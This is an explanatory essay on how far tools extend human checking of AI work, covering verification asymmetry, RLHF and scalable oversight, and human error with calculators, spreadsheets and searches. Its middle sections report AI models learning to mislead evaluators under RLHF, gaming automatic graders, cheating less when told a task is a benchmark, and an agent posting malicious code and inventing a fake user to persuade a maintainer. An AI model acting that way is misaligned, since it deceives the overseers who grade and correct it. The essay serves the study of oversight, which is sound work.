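# How far tools can extend human checking of long and complex AI solutions

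## What does it mean to check a solution, and what do tools add?

Verification, or checking, means deciding whether a proposed solution is correct. It is separate from producing the solution, and often a different person does it, as when a referee reads a mathematician's proof or an auditor goes through a company's accounts. When the checker uses any aid, from a pocket calculator to an AI assistant, the work is called tool-assisted verification. It has become more important because AI systems now write proofs, programs and research arguments that few people can judge unaided, while the people who train and test those systems still depend on such judgements. Methods for supervising AI on tasks that people could not judge well alone are called scalable oversight. Tools clearly let people check more, but researchers disagree about whether they let people check enough as solutions grow longer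 and harder.

### Why checking can be cheaper than solving

One way to find two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8,633 is to try dividing it by the prime numbers in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on). This fails 23 times before reaching 89, which goes into 8,633 exactly 97 times. Someone who already has the answer, 89 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication.

The gap becomes enormous with larger numbers. The security company RSA published the RSA numbers, each the product of two large secret primes, as a challenge to codebreakers. In 2020 a team needed thousands of computers and several months to factor the 250-digit RSA-250. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI startup Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on social media and announced that it divides RSA-260, but explained almost nothing about his method. People could check his claim without knowing the method. As Hall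 (2026) pointed out in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, a single division confirms the result.

Later that month, Stephen Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to help factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number (896 is its length in binary digits). The search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026); a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year. Weis (2026) printed both factors in *RSA-896*, so a reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489. Since 919 × 489 = 449,391, their product must end in 391, and RSA-896 does. A mismatch would have shown that the factors were wrong, but many wrong pairs would also pass this test, so confirming the factors requires the full multiplication.

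Checking is easy here partly because the answer comes with evidence that it is correct. It is very hard to confirm that a 270-digit number has exactly two prime factors without knowing the factors. If they are given, a computer only needs to multiply them and run a quick test on each to confirm that it is prime. People can also prepare such evidence in advance. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the examples of an answer key, which makes answers to a competition problem trivial to check, and test cases, which spare a programmer from reading code line by line.

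Some tasks are at least as hard to check as to do. In Wei's other examples, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every fact in an essay may take longer than writing it. Testing a diet of bison and broccoli takes years, even though someone can propose it in seconds.

### Bounded and unbounded checks

Now suppose the solution is a forty-page plan for a chain of bakeries. A checker can add up the columns of the cash-flow table in an afternoon. But the plan also rests on guesses about how many people will walk past each shop, how rents will change, and how nearby supermarkets will respond. To judge those guesses, the checker needs roughly the same knowledge as someone writing a good plan, and no procedure gives a clear yes or no. A long research argument is similarly hard to check because the reader must see that each step follows from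 earlier ones and notice what the author left out.

The post *benchmarking real work* separates two reasons why a task can be hard to evaluate. The goal may be unclear, or it may be hard to check whether a clear goal has been met. The bakery plan has both problems. A "good" plan might mean profit within two years or survival for ten, and even after the owners choose one, only running the bakery will show whether the plan meets that goal.

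In *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics teaching, Osano (2026) distinguishes bounded from unbounded checks. A bounded check confirms an answer locally and with little effort, using a short, fixed procedure that doesn't require reconstructing the work. An unbounded check has no such procedure. It takes nearly as much competence as solving the problem, and sometimes more, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid.

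Osano works through one case of each. The bounded case concerns a matrix, a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. An eigenvector is a list, not all zeros, that the matrix only scales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Suppose an AI system reports that the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) scales the list (1, −1) by a factor of 3. The checker multiplies: 2×1 + 1×(−1) = 1, and 1×1 + 2×(−1) = −1. The list is unchanged, so the factor is 1 and the report is wrong. Osano later remarks that a student who could not have found the eigenvectors cannot run this check. That seems too strong and fits poorly with the paper's own definition, since multiplying a list by a matrix is much easier than finding the matrix's eigenvectors.

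A fishery illustrates the unbounded case. In a standard model, a stock of P fish grows each year by rP(1 − P/K), where r is the natural growth rate and K is the largest stock the lake can support. Growth peaks at rK/4, when P = K/2, so rK/4 is the largest constant yearly catch that the stock can replace. An AI system might return this figure as the safe catch. The algebra is correct, and substituting the answer back into the equation reveals no error.

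The figure leaves no margin for error. If r is 0.4 and K is 10,000 tonnes, it gives a catch of 1,000 tonnes a year. But if the true r is 0.36, the stock can never grow by more than 900 tonnes a year, and a steady catch of 1,000 tonnes wipes it out. To object, the checker has to know that surveys of fish stocks are noisy, that the model leaves out bad seasons, and that a defensible answer would be a range below rK/4.

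The two-way split is rough. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares sorting tasks into easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify with sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. The "unbounded" label has the same problem, because it groups tasks that are hard to check for different reasons. Checking the fishery example takes expertise, checking the diet takes years, and the bakery plan has no agreed standard of success. A tool that helps with one of these may do nothing for another. The labels also fit individual checks better than whole tasks, since even the bakery plan contains many sums that are easy to check.

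### Wrong verdicts and limited budgets

A checker can approve a wrong solution (false acceptance) or reject a correct one (false rejection). Where only an unbounded check exists, a checker can reduce one kind of error by making the other more likely. For example, someone who rejects every plan never approves a bad one, but is useless because they also reject every good one.

The number of false acceptances depends on how many items are reviewed as well as how carefully. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a theoretical paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, gives the example of a review agency. The agency receives three times as many applications because AI helps people write them, while better screening halves its error rate. If it used to approve 20 harmful applications out of 1,000, it now approves 30 out of 3,000, even though each review is more reliable.

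Every checker also has a limited budget of time, attention and expertise. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) define a verifier as an agent with a budget B who examines an alleged error and returns one of three results: upheld, rejected or unresolved. The unresolved result is easy to forget. A referee who runs out of time on page 30 of a proof has left the rest unchecked, but an editor may still want a yes or a no. The unfinished check then becomes an acceptance or a rejection without the evidence to support it.

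The budget can grow or shrink over time. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models an organisation's expertise as a stock, where next year's capacity is what remains of this year's plus what people gain from practice and training. In that model, expertise can replace some of the evidence from an external checker, and a tool that reliably supplies such evidence reduces the incentive to maintain the human skill. The paper acknowledges that other tools have the opposite effect and make expert interpretation more valuable.

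Delegating the checking to an AI system does not remove the limit on how much a person can check. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that as long as a person remains accountable for the outcome, somebody must verify the delegated check, and then any delegation of that verification, until the chain ends with a human reviewer of limited capacity. This establishes that a person must do the final check, but not how much work it takes, which could be a week of reading or a single multiplication.

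### Five kinds of aid

A calculator does the arithmetic, but the person must choose what to calculate and work out what the result means for the solution. A computer algebra system, such as Mathematica, Maple or SageMath, manipulates formulas and exact numbers. It can solve the fishery equation, but the person must supply the right equation and the conditions under which it holds. A search engine finds documents that bear on a factual claim, and the person judges whether they are reliable and support the claim. An AI assistant can go through an entire solution, explain the steps and point out possible errors, but the person must decide whether its explanations and objections are right. A proof assistant (Lean is the main example) checks every logical step of a proof written in a formal language, but the person must confirm that the formal theorem is the one they cared about.

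The essay *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) matches some of these aids to the output of language models: a calculator for simple calculations, Lean for proofs, and a click on the link for a web address that the model may have invented. Each of these checks is limited and can establish less than a hurried user assumes. For example, a working link shows that a page exists, but the reader has to read the page to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

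AI assistants differ from the other four tools in that they produce plausible output on almost anything and do not mark where their competence ends. A calculator, as Osano notes, is reliable within its domain and gives no answer outside it, so a user is unlikely to mistake it for a source of advice on fish stocks. An assistant's breadth makes it the only one of the five that can give a verdict on the unbounded parts of a solution, such as the bakery's rents or the choice of a growth model, but that verdict may itself need an unbounded check.

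### The claim that tools only move the limit

Marro and colleagues think that tools let people verify more but don't remove the limit on what they can verify. Their paper proposes a way to compare AI models when people can no longer judge whole answers, and an appendix explains why they expect ordinary checking to fail. Directing the checking takes more mental effort as solutions get longer and more intricate, and they argue that at some point this effort "exceeds human capacity regardless of tool support."

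The reasoning takes up one short paragraph, and it breaks down into these premises:

1. Tools enlarge the set of solutions that a person can check, but some solutions stay outside it.
2. The person must operate each tool correctly. Giving it the wrong input, command or question is misoperation.
3. The person must interpret the output correctly. Drawing a conclusion that the output does not support is misreading.
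4. The person must trust the implementation, which means relying on the tool's hardware and software to be free of relevant faults.
5. Longer and more complex solutions demand more work in directing the tools: choosing what to check, with which tool, and fitting the results together.
6. This work eventually exceeds what a person can do, and no tool prevents it.

Marro and colleagues argue for these claims but do not measure them. Their experiments test the proposed benchmark. The researchers do not estimate how long a solution can be before checking fails, or how fast the work of directing tools grows.

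People can misuse a tool, misread its output or trust it when they shouldn't, even when the solution is short. For example, someone checking 89 × 97 as a factorization of 8,633 will wrongly reject it if they type 98 instead of 97. These errors explain why tool-assisted checks go wrong, but they do not by themselves put a ceiling on the length of solution people can check. The argument for a ceiling depends on the claim that directing the tools takes more work as solutions get longer, and that nothing can limit that growth.

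The idea that human work grows with the task has some theoretical support. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models human effort on the hardest tasks, in which it includes frontier research and product strategy, as H ∼ (ν + c_v)E, where E is the size of the task, ν is its novelty, and c_v is the human effort needed to review each unit of work. Perfect automatic checking would reduce c_v to zero but leave νE, because knowing whether an output is correct does not tell anyone what the correct output is. The νE term is the effort of specifying the work rather than checking it, but it is relevant here because a person who directs a checking tool also has to specify what would count as correct.

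Factoring, however, shows that the work of directing tools does not grow with every kind of problem. Finding the factors takes a few minutes for 8,633, which has 4 digits, and 30 GPU-years for RSA-896, which has 270. In both cases, a person with software that handles long numbers can check the answer with one multiplication. Someone defending the claim that this work grows could fairly answer that the claim is about long solutions, and a pair of factors is a short solution to a hard problem.

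Long formal proofs test that answer. Marro and colleagues discuss proof assistants separately and raise three objections. Many tasks are hard to translate into a formal language. The specification, the formal statement of what the solution must achieve, may be wrong. And if an AI system writes a formal proof too long for anyone to read, people must trust the system they set out to evaluate. The last objection is weaker than the other two, because a proof assistant checks proofs with a small program, the kernel, which applies the same rules regardless of a proof's author or length. The person therefore doesn't need to trust the AI system's honesty or skill, but does have to rely on the kernel and on the formal statement of the theorem.

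## Why does training AI depend on people being able to check its work?

A referee who approves a wrong proof misleads the people who rely on it. If a company uses such verdicts to train an AI system, the mistake also makes the system more likely to produce similar work. The accuracy of human checking therefore affects what AI systems learn to do.

### How a judgement becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a number, the reward. The training procedure then makes highly rewarded behaviour more common. A chess program can take its reward from the result of the game. No rule says how good a summary of a report is, so developers build a reward from human opinion, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has three steps:

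1. People grade the system's outputs, or pick the better of two.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those grades or choices.
3. They train the original system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used the method to train agents on Atari games and simulated robot movement. People compared pairs of clips, which lasted one or two seconds according to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019). They judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and the reward model scored the rest. About an hour of human time was enough to teach some new behaviours.

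The reward model gives every output a score, and a formula uses the scores of two outputs to predict which one a person will choose. In the version in *B-Pref* (2021), if outputs X and Y have total scores x and y, the predicted chance that someone prefers X is eˣ / (eˣ + eʸ). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead for X gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

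The scores fit people's choices whether or not the choices were right. Suppose three-quarters of evaluators prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy correct one. The best fit then puts the wrong answer about 1.1 points ahead, because the odds are 3 to 1 and e^1.1 is roughly 3. More evaluators of the same kind would only make the estimate of their mistaken preference more precise. Random mistakes do less damage, since they narrow the gap between two scores but usually leave the better answer ahead.

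*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF to the language model GPT-3, using human rankings of its outputs. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training also made the models more truthful. So training for approval can improve accuracy, at least where people can tell good answers from bad ones.

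### The oversight budget

People can judge a two-second clip quickly, but most useful work takes longer to judge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) calls the resulting problem scalable oversight and gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, the robot's reward would reflect how happy the user would be after inspecting the room for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training attempt, so developers use quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot can score well on that signal by hiding the mess under a rug.

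Amodei and colleagues proposed using limited oversight for a small number of thorough judgements. The robot would learn which easily checked signals predict a good inspection, and when those signals stop being reliable. It would then gain little by hiding the mess, because the thorough inspections would expose the trick. As a first experiment, they suggested showing an agent its reward in a random 10% of episodes and testing whether it learned nearly as fast as one that always saw its reward.

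This plan assumes that the thorough judgement is correct and that its only drawback is the effort it takes. If a person would approve a wrong result even after inspecting it, more inspections of the same kind make the problem worse.

### How approval can favour the less accurate system

Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of a model. Researchers call each version a policy, meaning a rule for producing outputs. The figures in this example are invented.

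Policy A is correct 30% of the time. Evaluators approve 90% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, so out of 1,000 answers they approve 270 correct ones and 140 wrong ones, an approval rate of 41%. Policy B is correct only 25% of the time, but its wrong answers are more convincing. Evaluators approve 90% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones, so out of 1,000 answers they approve 225 correct ones and 375 wrong ones, an approval rate of 60%.

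Training on approval therefore favours B, the less accurate policy. Even users who see only approved answers are worse off with B, because about 66% of A's approved answers are correct, compared with 37.5% of B's.

The ranking reverses here because evaluators approve a larger share of B's wrong answers than of A's. If they approved half of the wrong answers from both policies, A would score 0.62 and beat B.

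Simple algebra shows how strong the incentive is. Let c be the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that evaluators approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve. The approval rate is then ct + (1 − c)f. Raising c by one percentage point adds t − f points to the approval rate, while raising f by one point adds 1 − c. For policy A, either change adds 0.7 points. For policy B, raising c by one point adds 0.4 points, while raising f by one point adds 0.75.

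So once a model is persuasive, becoming more persuasive can increase its reward almost twice as much as becoming more accurate. This incentive is stronger on harder tasks, because the model has more wrong answers that could win approval. The formula does not account for how easily a model can make either change, and a model that can easily improve its accuracy may still do so.

### An experiment with human evaluators

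In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training produces this pattern. They used two tasks for which they could establish the right answer independently, and asked people to judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, each question was about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had two possible answers. The model chose one and argued for it. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per question, which is far too short to read the whole passage. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

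The researchers trained the reading model in two ways. One reward model imitated human verdicts on this particular task, and the other learned from the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. False acceptance rose in every case:

| Training reward | False acceptance before | False acceptance after | Change in approval (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
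| Reading, task-specific | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 |
| Reading, general | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 |

Correctness barely changed, so the extra approval came mostly from more convincing mistakes. In the reading task, the trained model invented or cherry-picked evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own test cases, and wrong programs often passed all of them. Evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs than the original's, spending 558 seconds rather than 540 and writing slightly more tests.

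The programming result needs some care because automatic tests, rather than people, determined the reward. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. The model learned to pass these weak tests, and its mistakes then fooled people too. Both models were small, at about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators had no AI assistant. The experiment shows that ordinary training can make people worse at checking, but the size of the effect may be quite different for today's models and better-equipped evaluators.

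### Too little time, or too little ability?

The evaluators would presumably have caught more errors with a day per question instead of three minutes. The post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that the shortage of time is the more central difficulty. On this view, a person could eventually understand almost any single action by an AI system, but the system takes too many actions for anyone to study each one. In an example from the discussion below the post, an AI agent fixes a bug. A reviewer may have to understand parts of the existing code, the agent's tests and the record of what it did to judge the fix and rule out a hidden vulnerability.

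Suppose a company can pay for 5,000 hours of review. Spread over 100,000 outputs, that is three minutes each. If a proper check takes eight hours, the company can check only 625 outputs. The better choice depends on how much a model learns from each verdict. The post suggests that if larger models learn more from each example, developers may do best to collect far fewer but much more careful judgements. Speed also matters, since an agent may have to wait for a reviewer to approve a risky action.

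The post also says that this reasoning would not apply to any actions so subtle that checking one would cost more than the whole AI project, since an unaffordable check is no more useful than an impossible one. The author expects the first very powerful systems to be not much smarter than people, and so thinks few of their dangerous actions would be that subtle.

Other researchers put more weight on ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists the cost of frequent evaluation and the complexity of AI behaviour as separate challenges. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) describes weaker AI systems overseeing stronger ones and models how the chance of success depends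 on the abilities of both.

In November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared human supervision of a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). The comparison is persuasive for work that takes expertise to judge, since a five-year-old can't audit a company. It is weaker for work that needs only a limited check, such as looking at a jigsaw puzzle to see whether it is finished, which a five-year-old can do.

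Wen and colleagues' results partly support both views. Their task-specific reward model learned from people who had judged answers without a time limit, yet training a model with it still led hurried evaluators to accept many more wrong answers. So giving more time to the people who supply the training data was not enough to prevent the problem. But the final evaluators had only three minutes, and it is unknown whether evaluators with more time would have been fooled as often.

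The experiment also suggests that training can increase the time people need to check a program. After training, the model wrote programs with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, which take longer to understand, so the time allowed for checking before training may no longer be enough.

These views call for different remedies. If people lack time, checks need to be faster and each verdict put to better use. If people lack the ability, they need something different to judge or help with judging it, for example from an AI assistant or a debate between two AI systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress on such methods in limited settings, but no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

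### Rewards that don't need a human verdict

For some tasks, developers can train a model without having people judge each output. They can run a program the model writes on a set of unit tests, each of which compares the program's output on one input with the expected result. They can also check numerical answers against an answer key, or reward formal proofs that a proof assistant accepts. People still write the tests, the key or the formal statement, but they do this once, and a computer can then grade any number of attempts. Grading each attempt takes almost no human time, and a confident tone doesn't affect the result.

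Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness as a control. These models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the misleading answers.

However, an automatic reward is only as good as its test. In the programming task, a correct program had to pass all the tests in the dataset, an average of 34 per problem. The model learned to produce incorrect programs that looked convincing from an automatic reward that used only the two easiest tests. Even a long list of tests covers only some of the possible inputs. A reward based on an answer key gives full marks to a right answer even if the reasoning behind it is bad.

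Much work has no adequate test. A computer can grade the sums in the bakery plan, but not the guesses behind them. People must also judge parts of research arguments, policy advice and decisions about what a program should do. If developers train a model only on the parts that a computer can grade, the training doesn't directly reward it for doing the rest well.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes Constitutional AI, in which people write principles and an AI system uses them to generate feedback, as a partial substitute for continuous human judgement. This saves people a great deal of time. But the approval formula also applies to an AI grader, and a policy that gets more of its wrong answers past that grader will gain in the same way as policy B.

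### Learning to game the grader

Most recent evidence is about reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole in an automatic grader to earn a high score without doing the task. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat across 25 ordinary scenarios. In December 2026, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash (*Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs.

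These figures show that cheating rates vary greatly between current models and that some developers have made cheating rare, at least in tests. They don't measure how often people accept wrong answers, so they neither confirm nor refute Wen and colleagues' finding.

A model may behave differently when it knows that someone is testing it. A tentative experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used only one task, so it cannot show how far other measured rates understate cheating.

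The same post describes how peralice almost accepted a model's inaccurate account even while looking for cheating. An automatic grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, but peralice skimmed them and thought the grader was wrong because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the model had reported slightly different numbers from those in its code, and that the difference mattered.

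Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 paper on human preferences, warned about this kind of training in November 2026. He said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." Field reports that he and Hinton regard RLHF as a temporary fix, because it rewards a high score rather than genuine help, and that AI systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent in a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, then created a fake user to persuade the project's maintainer that its request was reasonable.

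*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano said in another of the lectures that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. Wen and colleagues' experiment and the 2026 tests support the concern about gaming, but they do not establish his three-year forecast, which also depends on how quickly AI improves and how developers respond.

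Christiano doubts that better checking will be enough. According to the summary accompanying Patel's interview with him, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

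## What mistakes do people make when they operate tools and read the results?

People can get a wrong answer from a calculator that works correctly, either by entering the wrong calculation (misoperation) or by misinterpreting the result (misreading). LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, gave 120 university students an on-screen calculator and asked them to evaluate −5.25². The exponent applies only to the 5.25, so the answer is −27.5625, but only seven students got it right. About 18% misoperated the calculator by typing −5.25 × −5.25. Another 62% typed 5.25 × 5.25, a sensible first step, but nearly all of them misread the result by giving the positive number as their answer.

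### Typing the wrong number

One keystroke can matter a great deal on an infusion pump, which delivers a drug to a patient at a set rate. *Reducing number entry errors* describes a case in which a nurse set a pump to 68 millilitres per hour instead of 6.8, and the patient died the next day. The pump had not malfunctioned, but its decimal-point key needed a harder press than the digit keys, and the pump gave no warning when a press failed to register.

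Other pumps change what the user types. *Unreliable numbers* reports that the Baxter Colleague pump ignores the decimal point in numbers above 99, so an entry of 100.5 would become 1005, ten times the intended rate. On every device in the study, the delete key stopped working properly once the user had typed too many digits, so a person who tried to correct a mistake could create another.

Users also choose settings they don't understand. Nurses had to select the type of tubing on one pump, and *How external and internal resources influence user action* reports that some picked an option without knowing what its name meant. This was usually harmless because many wards used only one type, but treatments such as chemotherapy could require a different type with different pressure settings.

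It is hard to say how often such mistakes cause harm. The US Food and Drug Administration received 56,000 reports of pump-related adverse events between 2005 and 2009, according to *Ambulatory chemotherapy*, but the causes included mechanical and software faults as well as errors in programming the pump. A software fault can turn 10 millilitres per hour into 100, and someone who sees only the final rate cannot tell this from a typing error.

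### Do people notice a wrong answer?

If the device gives no warning, the user has to notice that the number looks wrong. LaCour and colleagues tested whether students would notice by altering a calculator to show wrong answers to certain problems, however carefully the students typed. They told the students that they were trying out a tutoring program.

The first study involved 240 students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, half of whom had the altered calculator. It added 15% to the correct answer on two of six problems. The researchers looked for three signs of suspicion:

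1. The student typed the same calculation at least twice.
2. The student saw the wrong answer but submitted the right one.
3. The student mentioned a problem with the calculator in a feedback box at the end.

The researchers used the first two signs to judge students' suspicion on each problem. Few students showed any, so in a second study, with 120 students at Texas Tech University, the researchers increased the added error to 120%. They also included two answers that broke a basic rule of arithmetic. Each percentage below covers only the students who used the calculator on that problem.

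| Problem | Correct answer | Answer shown | Showed suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942 (first study) | 52 | 60 | 21% |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 (first study) | 563.83 | 648 | 7% |
| 1,994 − 1,942 (second study) | 52 | 114 | 61% |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 (second study) | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 15% |
| −9 × −7 (second study) | 63 | −63 | 58% |
| 0.5 × 0.9 (second study) | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26% |

Only 4 of the 120 students with the altered calculator mentioned it at the end of the first study, compared with 47 of 120 in the second. The feedback box had no question about the calculator, so some students may have had doubts they didn't report.

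Students with better general number skills were more likely to become suspicious in all three studies. Everyday wording also helped, but only when the error was large. Half of the students saw the subtraction as a question about how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994. This wording didn't help in the first study, where the wrong answer was 60, because that is a believable age. It made students much more likely to become suspicious when the wrong answer was 114, which is an absurd age.

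Making the calculator wait four seconds before showing an answer had no detectable effect. In the third study, the researchers offered 122 students the chance to win a gift card for good performance. These students scored higher on the other maths questions than those in the earlier studies but were no more suspicious of the calculator, so effort alone apparently doesn't make people question a tool.

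The experiment probably exaggerates how often people miss ordinary typing errors. A student who types 1,924 instead of 1,942 may spot the wrong digits on the screen, but these students had typed everything correctly. Calculators are also almost never wrong, so trusting them is reasonable. However, a user who chooses the wrong calculation is in much the same position as these students, because the screen shows exactly what they meant to type.

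### Errors in spreadsheets

A spreadsheet lets a checker see every formula, but it also gives the builder many more chances to make a mistake. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that 3.9% of cells contained an error across 14 laboratory studies with 967 participants. This percentage is called the cell error rate. Researchers who follow the method in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) count each error once, in the cell where it began, even if it makes other cells wrong.

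If each cell has a chance p of being wrong and a final figure depends on n cells, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 3.9%, this is about 63% for 25 cells and 98% for 100. The formula makes the simplifying assumption that errors occur independently, but inspections of real spreadsheets also show that errors are common. Panko combines several sets of inspections, most by commercial auditors, which found errors in 94% of 85 working spreadsheets. Many of these errors do little damage, and *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy* puts the share of spreadsheets with a "show stopper" error at about 5%.

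People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. They write 95% to 98% of formulas correctly, according to *Thinking is Bad* (2008). But reviewers who look at every formula find only 50% to 60% of the errors researchers planted. Panko's later review gives an average of 60% over nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants.

Detection rates differ widely between errors. In one experiment that Panko describes, experienced developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 10% of them caught each of the three hardest errors, fewer than 60% caught even the simplest, and nobody found all 14. Omissions, such as leaving a cost out of a budget, are especially hard to find because there is no faulty cell to look at. In another experiment, experienced reviewers finished sooner than inexperienced ones but found no more errors.

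People also underestimate their own mistakes. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) describes an experiment in which students built a spreadsheet and then estimated the chance that it contained an error. The median estimate was 10%, but 86% of the spreadsheets had errors. When the researchers told the class this and asked who thought their spreadsheet was among the 14% without errors, well over half raised their hands.

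Programs that flag suspicious spreadsheet cells found 50% to 80% of planted errors in early tests, but they did far worse on errors that people had made naturally. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), 33 human reviewers found 56% of 97 such errors, while two programs flagged fewer than 1%. The likely reason is that 84% of the errors were mistakes in planning. The programs have no information about what a formula should calculate, so they are unlikely to flag one that correctly calculates the wrong thing. The test covered only automatic flags, not the programs' other features, such as maps showing how cells depend on each other.

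A 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff became a famous example of a spreadsheet error. It reported that rich countries with public debt above 90% of GDP had average growth of −0.1% a year. Robert Pollin recalls in LSE's *Public debt, GDP growth and austerity* that politicians who favoured spending cuts cited the paper, including George Osborne in Britain and Paul Ryan in the United States. Pollin and his colleagues recalculated the figure as 2.2% in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013).

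The mistake that made "Growth in a Time of Debt" famous was a spreadsheet formula that averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49. This left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark, even though Belgium alone had 26 years of debt above 90% of GDP. But the wrong range lowered average growth in the high-debt group by only 0.3 percentage points. Most of the gap between the published and corrected averages came from leaving out some years of available data and not weighting countries by how many years they had spent in the high-debt group. A reviewer could find the wrong range by comparing the formula with the table, but judging the other two choices required knowledge of economics and statistics.

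Several people had tried and failed to reproduce the result from public data, which suggested that something was wrong but didn't show what. Herndon and colleagues identified the causes after Reinhart and Rogoff sent them the spreadsheet.

### When searching makes a false story more believable

A search engine's results depend on the words the user types, and people checking a doubtful story often take those words from the story itself. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments on this effect, run between 2019 and 2021. The researchers asked Americans whether popular news articles were true, and encouraged or required some participants to search online first. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and the researchers treated the fact-checkers' most common verdict as correct.

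In every experiment, searching made people more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true:

| Experiment | Who was compared | Increase in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles | Searchers and non-searchers | 5.7 | 19% |
| 2. New articles | Same people before and after searching | 7.1 | 22% |
| 3. Articles several months old | Same people before and after searching | 6.6 | 18% |
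| 4. Articles about COVID-19 | Same people before and after searching | 6.7 | 20% |
| 5. New articles, with searches recorded | Searchers and non-searchers | 10.7 | not given |

The relative figures are larger because most people did not believe the false articles to begin with. In the first experiment, the figures imply that about 30% of non-searchers believed them, compared with about 36% of those told to search. In the second, 17.6% of people who had correctly rejected a false article changed their verdict to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly accepted one changed theirs to false.

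The fifth experiment helps explain why. The researchers recorded the top ten Google results for each search and judged their quality using independent ratings of news sites. People who saw at least 10% of links from unreliable sites were more likely to believe the false article than people who hadn't searched, but people who saw only very reliable sites were not. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers did not randomly assign which sites people saw.

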